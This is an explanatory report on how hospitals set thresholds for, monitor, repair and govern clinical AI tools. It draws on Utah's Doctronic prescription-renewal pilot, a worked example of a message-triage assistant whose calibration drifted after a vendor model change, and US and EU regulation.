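High-risk errors were also concentrated in a few questions. On each of the 15 worst, between 53% and 97% of the models chose a high-risk answer when they had only the question. If the same is true of a hospital's cases, a rule that sends a few known types of case to a doctor could prevent more harm than a stricter confidence threshold for all cases.

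### Conformal risk control

Conformal risk control uses labelled cases to set a threshold that keeps a chosen error rate below a limit on average. For example, a hospital could use it to miss no more than 10% of urgent messages on average. The method does not require calibrated probabilities.

1. Collect *n* urgent messages that played no part in building the system, and note the score of each.
2. For each possible threshold, count the messages that score below it. These are the misses.
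3. Choose the highest threshold at which (misses + 1) / (n + 1) is at most 10%.

The added 1 allows for the possibility that the assistant will miss the next urgent message. With 100 urgent messages, the assistant may miss at most nine. At the 10% action threshold it misses ten, and 11/101 is 10.9%, so the hospital must lower the threshold until the assistant catches one more.

The guarantee holds on average across many hospitals or many repetitions of the procedure. If a hospital sets its threshold using only 100 urgent messages, its true miss rate could plausibly be from 5% to 16%. The guarantee also covers all urgent messages together, so the assistant could meet it while missing 8% of those in English and 30% of those in Spanish.

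The limit on missed urgent messages depends on exchangeability, which means that the new urgent messages and the labelled ones are as alike as if someone had shuffled them together. Some kinds of drift do not affect this. The winter virus doubled the number of urgent messages without changing how patients described their symptoms, so the limit would still hold, even though the stated probabilities would be wrong. Exchangeability would fail if a portal fault cut messages short or a new model version halved every message's score.

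The labels also take a long time to collect. A random monthly sample of 200 messages contains about ten urgent ones, so collecting 100 urgent messages would take ten months. The silent evaluation is the best time to set such a threshold if reviewers can label every message.

### Fixed prohibitions

A fixed prohibition blocks an action however confident the model is. For example, ordinary software can compare each renewal request with a list of banned drugs and pass every match to a doctor. Calibration drift cannot weaken this rule, but the rule covers only the dangers someone has listed.

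| Method | Guarantee | Assumption | Drift that breaks it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abstention below 95% confidence | At most 5% of the answers given are wrong | Confidence is calibrated on current cases | Any change that makes confidence too high |
| Conformal threshold | On average, at most 10% of urgent messages missed | New urgent messages resemble the labelled ones | New wording, cut-off messages, a new model version |
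| Fixed prohibition | No automatic action in listed cases | The software recognises every listed case | A new drug or risk missing from the list |

A hospital can combine these methods by banning the actions it knows to be dangerous, sending uncertain cases to a person, and setting the remaining thresholds according to harm.

### Utah's staged scheme for renewing prescriptions

Utah has combined fixed prohibitions with staged autonomy, in which a system acts with less supervision as evidence of its safety accumulates. The state suspended some licensing rules so that the company Doctronic could use AI to renew prescriptions. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026), which the parties signed in October 2025, sets out the procedure. The patient proves their identity and photographs the pill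 bottle or label. The system checks a pharmacy database for a more recent prescription, asks about side effects, other drugs, allergies and changes in health, then approves the renewal or refers the case to a doctor. It may not handle controlled substances, start a new drug or change a treatment plan.

| Phase | Doctors' review | Measures added |
|---|---|---|
| 1: first 250 patients | Every renewal, before it goes to the pharmacy | Approval rate, agreement with doctors, technical success |
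| 2: next 1,000 patients | Every renewal, afterwards | Requests by patients and pharmacists for a doctor |
| 3: later patients | 5–10% of renewals each month | Patient satisfaction, time taken |

Patients and pharmacists can ask for a doctor at any stage, and an LLM judge screens every conversation. The Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026) adds that the system must show consistent safety in one phase before the next begins. But the agreement sets no numerical pass mark for any measure, which is a serious gap.

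How often a system matches doctors' decisions is also a weak measure if doctors would approve nearly every request. If they would approve 97%, a system that approved everything would match 97% of their decisions. The agreement partly solves this by requiring separate match rates for approvals and denials. However, doctors who see the system's decision before making their own may be inclined to copy it, as research staff did when labelling notes for the immunotherapy system.

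The numbers of patients are small for a decision of this kind. If doctors found no serious errors among the first 250 patients, the true rate could still be as high as 1.2%, too high for the 99% threshold in the earlier example. After 1,250 patients without a serious error, the upper limit would be about 0.24%. These limits are for all drugs together. The list covers about 190, so phase 1 includes little more than one patient per drug on average and could easily miss an error specific to one blood thinner. In phase 3, doctors who reviewed 50 of 1,000 monthly renewals would have a 78% chance of seeing no example of an error that affected one in 200. Under the plan, the company will also update the system as evidence comes in, so some early results will concern an older version.

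About three months after the January launch, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy reported on its *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* page that the pilot was still in phase 1. The office had received no reports of serious safety incidents but did not yet have robust evidence of benefit. Where the system and the doctors disagreed, Doctronic had rated the risk as minor to moderate at most. Outside testers had found weaknesses that deliberate misuse could exploit. In July, *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?* (Perrone, 2026) reported that doctors were still reviewing every refill and that the company expected to move to full automation soon.

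The Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) objected in April that it had learned of the agreement only after the fact, and 11 of its 14 members asked the state to suspend the pilot. The state refused because a doctor was reviewing every renewal. That is a good reason to continue phase 1, but it does not address the risk in phase 2, when renewals no longer need a doctor's prior approval.

The state did respond to specific objections. In May, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026) proposed removing flecainide, a drug for irregular heartbeat, from the list of approved drugs. Before each renewal of three drugs that prevent blood clots, the system would ask about bleeding, recent painkillers and planned procedures, and would refer the case to a doctor if any answer was yes. Patients taking these drugs would also get only a 30-day supply at first and have to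 see a doctor at about day 90. For chlorthalidone, a blood pressure drug, the memo proposed requiring a recent blood test. These rules are stricter where a wrong renewal would do more harm, as the threshold formula implies. The proposed changes also show that a list of approved drugs can be wrong at launch, even after several clinical experts have checked it.

The memo also addressed the problem of missing information, which no confidence threshold can fix. A pharmacy database shows which drugs a patient collected, but not whether the patient's kidneys have since begun to fail. The office recommended that Doctronic ask patients to share their medical records or book a free video appointment, and that it record the reason if they refuse. The office decided against requiring this because 22% of adults in Utah have no regular primary care provider.

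By October 2026, Utah was expanding the experiment. *Utah's AI physician experiment expands* (Bruce, 2026) lists pilots by Legion, Nolla and August AI alongside Doctronic's. *Utah launches health care AI push with new clinical pilots, outside evaluators* (Stevens, 2026) reports that the new pilots include acne care and physical therapy after childbirth. Using outside evaluators improves on the original agreement, which relied heavily on Doctronic's own monthly reports.

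### The case against too much caution

Every extra referral or alert has drawbacks, and a hospital that ignores these drawbacks can make care less safe. The best known is alert fatigue, in which staff who see too many alerts stop paying attention to them. Boulanger cites research in which clinicians overrode from about half to 96% of medication safety alerts. Smit and colleagues treated a false-positive rate above 33% as unacceptable for this reason. For the invented hospital, a 33% false-positive rate would mean 627 false alarms a month, compared with 252 at the 5% threshold.

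Even slight fatigue can cancel the gain from a lower threshold. Suppose nurses read everything the assistant flags at a 5% threshold and see 98 of the 100 urgent messages. A lower threshold doubles the number of flagged messages and catches one more urgent message. If the nurses then tire and skip just 2% of the flagged messages, they will see 97 urgent ones. At a threshold of 0.3%, the assistant would flag all 2,000 messages, which would leave the nurses with an unsorted inbox.

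The usual reply is that the hospital can keep a low threshold and vary how it presents the flags. Boulanger also cites evidence that clinicians comply more when only the most serious alerts interrupt them. The message assistant could alert a nurse immediately if a message scores 50% or higher, and move it up the list if it scores between 5% and 50%. More accurate alerts also help, but the Kenyan trial showed that they are not enough on their own.

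Delay is the other main drawback. Utah's memo says new patients may wait weeks or months for an appointment, while an AI renewal could take minutes. It also cites an estimate that about 125,000 deaths a year in the United States are associated with patients not taking their medication as prescribed. That number is a poor guide to how many deaths the pilot could prevent, because people also skip medication due to side effects, cost or forgetfulness. The memo does not estimate how many deaths result from late renewals.

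The memo argues more convincingly that ordinary care is often less careful than critics assume. Doctors covering for colleagues approve refills with little individual review, and telehealth services renew prescriptions for patients whose records they cannot see. Holding AI to a much higher standard could leave patients with a worse alternative. But the memo concedes that up-to-date records matter most in long-term illness, which the pilot targets. An automated system can also repeat one mistake across thousands of patients before anyone notices, more than one careless doctor would affect.

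A hospital can sometimes reduce the harm caused by caution without lowering its standards. Utah already lets pharmacists dispense an emergency refill of a non-controlled drug, for 30 days or the amount last dispensed, without the prescriber's approval. If the software refers a renewal to a doctor, the patient therefore need not go without the drug while waiting. Because an unnecessary referral then does less harm, a very high threshold for automatic renewal is easier to justify.

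## Responding to a failed check, and who is required to run them

A safety margin protects patients only while a fault is small, so the hospital also needs a plan for when a check fails. The invented hospital's assistant now flags every message that scores 5% or more. Suppose that in Monday morning's run of the 200 stored messages, 27 flags differ from the baseline, when the usual number is 6 and the alarm limit is 13. A second run gives 26. Random variation would add about as many flags as it removes, but 24 of the 27 messages have lost a flag and only 3 have gained one.

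### Checking the alarm and protecting patients

Staff first make sure the alarm is real. They confirm that nobody has altered the stored messages, and they compare the model's raw replies with the numbers the inbox software extracted from them. They also check that live messages reach the assistant in full.

If the alarm had come from the CUSUM chart, they would need to check the labels too. A new reviewer who labels every expiring prescription as urgent can set off the same alarm as a model that underrates risk. To find out which happened, an experienced colleague can relabel a sample of recent and older messages without seeing the earlier labels.

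Patients shouldn't have to wait for the answer. The hospital has three ways to limit harm that morning:

- It can lower the action threshold. If the assistant now states half the true odds, a threshold of 2.6% would catch the messages that 5% used to catch. But nobody knows the size of the error yet, and a lower threshold does little if the assistant has stopped recognising some kinds of urgent message.
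- Nurses can read every message the same day. At 2,000 messages a month and two minutes each, this takes a little over two hours a day.
- It can shut the tool down. For software that renews prescriptions without a doctor, this is the only safe choice, and the requests then go to doctors.

The invented hospital chooses full review and hides the scores so that nobody takes reassurance from a low one. The assistant keeps running in the background, in effect back in silent evaluation, so the hospital can study the fault on live messages without exposing patients to it.

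*Scalable Oversight for AI in Mental Health* (2026), which draws on 350,000 coaching conversations held between therapy sessions, warns that clinicians cannot keep reviewing every message and that fatigue causes errors. A hospital with ten times as many messages would need about 22 hours of reading a day, and might have to combine a much lower threshold with random checks of the rest. *Artificial Intelligence in Healthcare* notes that human review offers little protection if reviewers lack time or cannot reliably detect errors.

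### Finding the cause

The hospital's change log lists no edit to the prompt, the documents or the settings. The live scores dropped all at once on Friday evening, which suggests that the vendor changed something. The vendor confirms that it retired the hospital's dated snapshot that evening and redirected the hospital's requests to a newer version. It had emailed three months' notice to someone who no longer works at the hospital.

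The hospital knows the cause but still needs to find out how the new version behaves, so reviewers label every message for two weeks. Of about 1,000 messages, 50 are urgent. Although 50 is a small number, the labels suggest that the new version ranks messages as well as the old one did, but that the true odds of urgency are about twice the stated odds.

In an ordinary month, the new version would flag 300 messages instead of 350 and miss 10 urgent ones instead of 2. It would still meet the hospital's pre-launch requirement of flagging at least 85% of urgent messages. The alarm was still justified, because eight more patients a month would wait for a nurse.

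### Choosing the smallest adequate repair

| Repair | When it is enough | When it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Recalibration | Ranking is intact, but probabilities are too high or too low | The assistant ranks urgent messages below routine ones |
| Fix to the prompt, documents or data feed | The fault began with an edit, an outdated guideline or missing text | The new model cannot do the task well under any prompt |
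| Return to the old version | The old version did the task well and is still available | The patients or the medicine have changed |
| Replacement | Another system has passed its own silent run | The hospital has nothing ready to replace it with |

A small repair leaves most of the earlier evidence valid. If the hospital only recalibrates the model, it still knows how the model handles Spanish messages or long ones, whereas it has to test all of that again after replacing the model.

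But the smallest repair is not always enough. Suppose the cause had been a portal update that stopped sending subject lines to the assistant. If a patient wrote "chest pain" in the subject and "please call me" in the message, the message would get a low score. Recalibration would raise every score, so the nurses would get more false alarms, but that patient's message would stay near the bottom of the list. The hospital would have to repair the data feed.

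Recalibration is enough here because only the level of the scores is wrong. The hospital doubles the stated odds, using the logistic method described earlier. But with only 50 urgent messages, the right factor could plausibly be from about 1.4 to 3. If it is 3, a message with a corrected score of 5% has a true risk of about 7%.

### Testing the repair and returning to service

The team therefore freezes the correction and tests it silently on the next two weeks of messages, none of which were used to fit it. As before launch, the assistant must flag at least 85% of urgent messages and raise no more than 350 flags a month to pass. The corrected assistant flags 48 of 50 urgent messages and 172 messages in total. Its true sensitivity is plausibly between 86% and 99%, and it would raise 344 flags a month, so it passes.

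A tool should not return to use automatically after passing a silent run. *Clinical Harness for Governable Medical AI Skill Ecosystems* (2026), a proposal for controlling medical AI tools, would require named clinical and technical owners, acceptance criteria set in advance, rollback procedures and a record of unresolved risks at each step towards live use. At the invented hospital, the tool's two owners approve its return. For the first week, nurses see the scores but still read everything the same day.

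The monitoring has to start afresh as well, as it would after any version change, with a new baseline for the 200 stored messages.

### Reviewing the patients already affected

The review of past patients begins on Monday, as soon as staff believe the alarm is real. It has to go back to Friday morning's run, the last check that passed. About 200 messages have arrived since then, and the assistant left about 170 of them unflagged. Reviewers start with the unflagged messages that scored between 2.6% and 5%, which the old version would probably have flagged, then read the rest. The review takes less than six hours, and they can expect to find about one urgent message that nobody has dealt with. A nurse phones that patient at once and explains the delay.

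A month's delay in finding the fault would have left about 1,700 unflagged messages to read, which would take 57 hours. It would then matter much more to start with the 50 messages that had lost their flags, because they would contain 8 of the 10 missed urgent ones.

A hospital can do this only if it has kept the scores. *Real-World Adoption, Use, and Governance of an LLM-Based Electronic Health Record Search* (2026) describes Scout, a language-model tool that searches and summarises patient records across a health system. Staff ran 752 reusable tasks a total of 15,322 times. The system gave each task an identifier and logged every use, with the response, citations, cost and feedback, so the team could re-evaluate tasks after a model change and identify the affected users when a defect appeared.

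Hospitals also need to decide beforehand what they owe patients after a failure. *Beyond the algorithm* (Agyei, 2026) proposes a framework for clinical AI that includes patient communication and redress, alongside monitoring and incident investigation. Agyei stresses that the law does not already impose every duty in the framework.

### When there is no old version to return to

The quickest repair for conventional software is often to reinstall the previous version. The invented hospital could not do that because the old model existed only on the vendor's servers. Even if a vendor still offers the old snapshot, returning to it will not fix a fault in the software that serves the model, like the bugs that affected Claude in 2025. A hospital that returns to an old snapshot also has to restore the prompt, documents, threshold and probability correction used with it.

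A hospital can prepare for a vendor retiring its model. The contract can require the vendor to send notice to a shared address and to keep both versions available long enough for a silent run, say three months. The hospital can also keep a second vendor's model in reserve, but it must run that model silently and recalibrate it from time to time, or the model will be untested when it is needed. A third option is to run an open-weight model on the hospital's own computers. No vendor can retire that model, but its medical knowledge will become outdated, and the hospital becomes responsible for the serving faults.

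None of these arrangements covers every failure, so staff have to be able to work without the tool. The invented hospital managed during the four weeks because its nurses could still spare two hours a day and knew how to judge a message. If it had cut a nursing post when the assistant arrived, or hired nurses who had only worked from flags, hiding the scores could have done more harm than the fault.

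As a safeguard, the hospital could practice working without the scores on one day each month, hiding them and having nurses read every message that same day. Patients would lose nothing as long as the nurses finished the inbox. The hospital would learn how long the work takes and collect a day of messages handled without the assistant's influence.

### Dividing the duties

The vendor sent its notice and the test ran on Saturday and Sunday, but no one read the notice or the results because it was nobody's job. *From Pilot Trap to Institutional Capacity* describes how, without structured oversight, responsibility for monitoring spreads across departments, version records become inconsistent, and user feedback may never reach the people with the authority to change the system.

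A register of tools is an easy first step. The NSW Agency for Clinical Innovation's *AI system implementation issues and risk mitigation* lists what such a register should record, including each tool's version, the people responsible and the date of the last review. With a register, the invented hospital would have seen that its contact for the assistant had left.

The hospital also has to decide who can stop a tool. Health Data Management's *ECRI says it will work with the FDA* (2026) distinguishes the powers to override an output immediately, suspend the tool across a unit, and restore it. Different people can hold these powers. In the invented hospital, any nurse can ignore a score and the nurse in charge can hide all scores, day or night, but only the two owners together can restore them. Stopping should be easier than restarting because a needless stop wastes some nursing time, while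 a premature restart can hurt patients.

The natural way to divide responsibility among organisations is by what each one can see. The vendor knows when it changes a model and may notice a fault that affects hundreds of customers. Only the hospital knows which of its messages were urgent and what the nurses did about them. A regulator can combine reports from many hospitals and compel a vendor to act, but it is usually the last to learn of a fault.

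*Towards Multi-Method Evaluation of AI in Health* (Montgomery-Taylor, Subramaniam et al., 2026) proposes a similar split. Developers would track drift and system stability, while organisations adopting a professional tool would evaluate the safety of the clinical workflow. The division is sensible but leaves out the failure that calibration checks are meant to find. A developer cannot tell that messages scored at 5% in one hospital carry a 10% risk unless the hospital shares its labels, and the paper acknowledges that separate data stores may limit monitoring across organisations. Hospitals therefore have to check calibration locally. They also have reason to examine the paper's proposed division critically, because nearly all its authors work for Google, which develops such models.

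The same paper compares monitoring to how hospitals review clinicians. US hospitals routinely review every clinician's work through ongoing professional practice evaluation, and use focused professional practice evaluation to look more closely at someone who is new or whose work has raised a concern. The invented hospital's monthly labels correspond to the ongoing evaluation, while its silent run before launch and the four weeks after the alarm correspond to the focused one.

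The comparison is useful because it places AI checks within a system that hospitals already staff, and in which a clinician can lose the right to practise there after a bad review. It is limited because a model, unlike a surgeon, can be replaced over a weekend by a different one under the same name, so the yearly or half-yearly schedule of much clinician review would be far too slow. One model can also read every message in a hospital, which gives it a wider reach than any one surgeon has.

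Who is liable is a separate question from who runs the checks. Vaidya (2026) reports in *AI vendors, health systems join physicians in liability for clinical AI* that the American Medical Association published a brief assigning distinct responsibilities to physicians, developers and healthcare organisations. The association represents doctors, who benefit if others share the liability. But its argument fits the invented case, since no nurse could have known on Saturday that the scores had changed.

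### The rules in force in late 2026

In the United States, the duties depend first on whether software is a medical device, because the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates devices. A law of 2016 excludes some decision-support software from that category, and FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), final guidance issued in January, explains how the agency reads the exclusion. To be exempt, software has to meet four conditions:

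1. It does not analyse medical images, signals or patterns.
2. It displays or analyses medical information about a patient, or other medical information.
3. It supports a healthcare professional's decisions about prevention, diagnosis or treatment.
4. It lets the professional review the basis for a recommendation independently, so that the professional does not rely mainly on the software.

The law firm Haynes Boone's summary, *A New Era for Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), gives the wording of the last three. The new guidance is more lenient than the 2022 version on one point. According to Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026), the FDA will not enforce the device rules against a tool that gives a single recommendation if only one is clinically appropriate and the tool meets the other conditions.

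It is unclear whether the message assistant qualifies for exemption. A nurse can read the message, but a score of 7% alone doesn't show what it is based on, and nurses who leave unflagged messages until the afternoon are relying mainly on the software. An assistant that quoted the phrases behind each score would have a stronger case for exemption. The status of tools that advise patients directly is clearer, because the CITI Program, which provides training in research compliance, notes that decision support for patients and caregivers is generally a device. An automatic reply that interprets a patient's symptoms would probably count as a device.

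For devices, the FDA allows a predetermined change control plan, in which the manufacturer describes future changes, how it will test them, and what risks they carry. The current rules are in the FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (August 2025). As Ballard Spahr's *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices* explains, once the agency has authorised the device with its plan, the manufacturer can make the covered changes without a new marketing application for each.

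Such a plan could cover a scheduled recalibration with a fixed test and pass mark. It is much less suited to an unannounced replacement of the underlying model, because nobody can describe in advance how an unknown model will behave. A company that builds a device on another firm's language model therefore needs to control which version it uses. The plans also bind only device manufacturers. If the message assistant is exempt, no FDA plan governs its updates, even though it can drift just as a device can.

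Authorisation also doesn't show that a tool works in a particular hospital. In *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes*, Lunde (2026) linked only 34 of the AI devices on the US market in December 2025 to registered prospective trials. Only three devices had evaluations that measured outcomes such as deaths or readmissions.

The FDA is looking for better evidence from devices in use. On 18 November 2026, Marcus Schabacker, who heads the patient-safety nonprofit ECRI, announced that the agency had given ECRI a contract to help develop a way to evaluate AI devices in hospitals over time. Health Data Management reports that ECRI is recruiting US hospitals, and that Schabacker gave no timetable, contract value or names of participants. ECRI's existing network for reporting device problems now also accepts reports about AI, and has begun to receive them. The network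 could help the invented hospital sooner than the contract could, because a report on Monday might warn other customers of the same vendor.

The EU AI Act divides the duties more explicitly. Article 72 requires the provider of a high-risk system to collect and analyse data on its performance throughout its life, following a written plan. Article 26 requires the organisation that uses the system to monitor it according to the provider's instructions and to keep its automatic logs for at least six months. The organisation must suspend use and inform the provider and the authorities if it has reason to think the system presents a risk. AI in a medical device counts as high-risk when an outside body must assess the device before sale.

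The original text of the Act applies these duties to AI in medical devices from 2 August 2027, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them to 2 August 2028 at the latest. Either way, they do not yet bind manufacturers or users in late 2026. Manufacturers already have to monitor their devices after sale under the EU's separate Medical Device Regulation, so the Act will mainly add duties for hospitals.

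### How much monitoring hospitals report

Nobody has a good count of how many hospitals monitor their AI. The two main reviews count publications, so they leave out hospitals that check their tools regularly but don't publish. They still show that hospitals have little published work from others to learn from.

Andersen and colleagues screened more than 13,000 records up to November 2023 and found 39 sources, 9 of which reported clinical use or testing. A third of the 39 were opinion pieces or narrative reviews, and another third were simulations. The reviewers found only one guideline, and it gave limited advice on which measures and statistical methods to use. Few sources explained their choice of methods.

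El Arab, Mustafa and colleagues (2026), in *Clinical AI Beyond Development*, searched for studies of clinical AI after development, up to February 2026. They included silent trials, studies of robustness and studies of how hospitals organise oversight. They found 18 studies, only some of which monitored a tool in live use. Most came from high-income countries, and many were about radiology. All the studies of language models tested safety before launch, so the review contains no evidence on monitoring these models in routine care.

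A few of the studies followed a problem through to a repair. In one, staff tracked routing failures, technical faults and user feedback, and responded by changing the routing rules, troubleshooting and replacing a model. In another, senior doctors gave cases a second reading, looked for the root causes of missed findings and compared software versions. El Arab and colleagues conclude that monitoring leads to action more readily when a hospital links it to a way of correcting faults. That is plausible, but they also note that almost no trials have tested monitoring systems or response plans. *Beyond Model Development in Healthcare AI*, a review of earlier reviews, lists questions that researchers still have to answer, including which measurements should trigger action.

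El Arab and colleagues ended their search before the Scout report appeared in November 2026. Scout is a language-model tool in live use whose logs supported repeated checks, so such monitoring exists. But the report covers only 29 days after the whole health system got access, and two of the 752 tasks staff had run had completed the central review for use across the organisation.

The same month, Yesil (2026) reported in *AI Deployment Ends Clinician Safety Oversight* that a review of 12 studies of clinical AI had found none with a formal mechanism for clinicians to oversee the tool after launch, although nearly all had involved clinicians in development and testing. Yesil names neither the review nor its authors, so readers cannot check how they chose the studies or what they counted as a formal mechanism. Yesil also concludes that monitoring after launch was "entirely absent", but this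 does not follow, because a study may leave out oversight that took place, and engineers can monitor a tool without a formal role for clinicians.

Many reporting guidelines and frameworks cover the development and evaluation of decision-support systems, but Evans (2026) notes limitations in how they deal with the involvement of healthcare professionals. A hospital may therefore have to work out for itself what part its clinicians should play in the checks. In the invented hospital, nurses kept patients safe during the four weeks when the scores were hidden.
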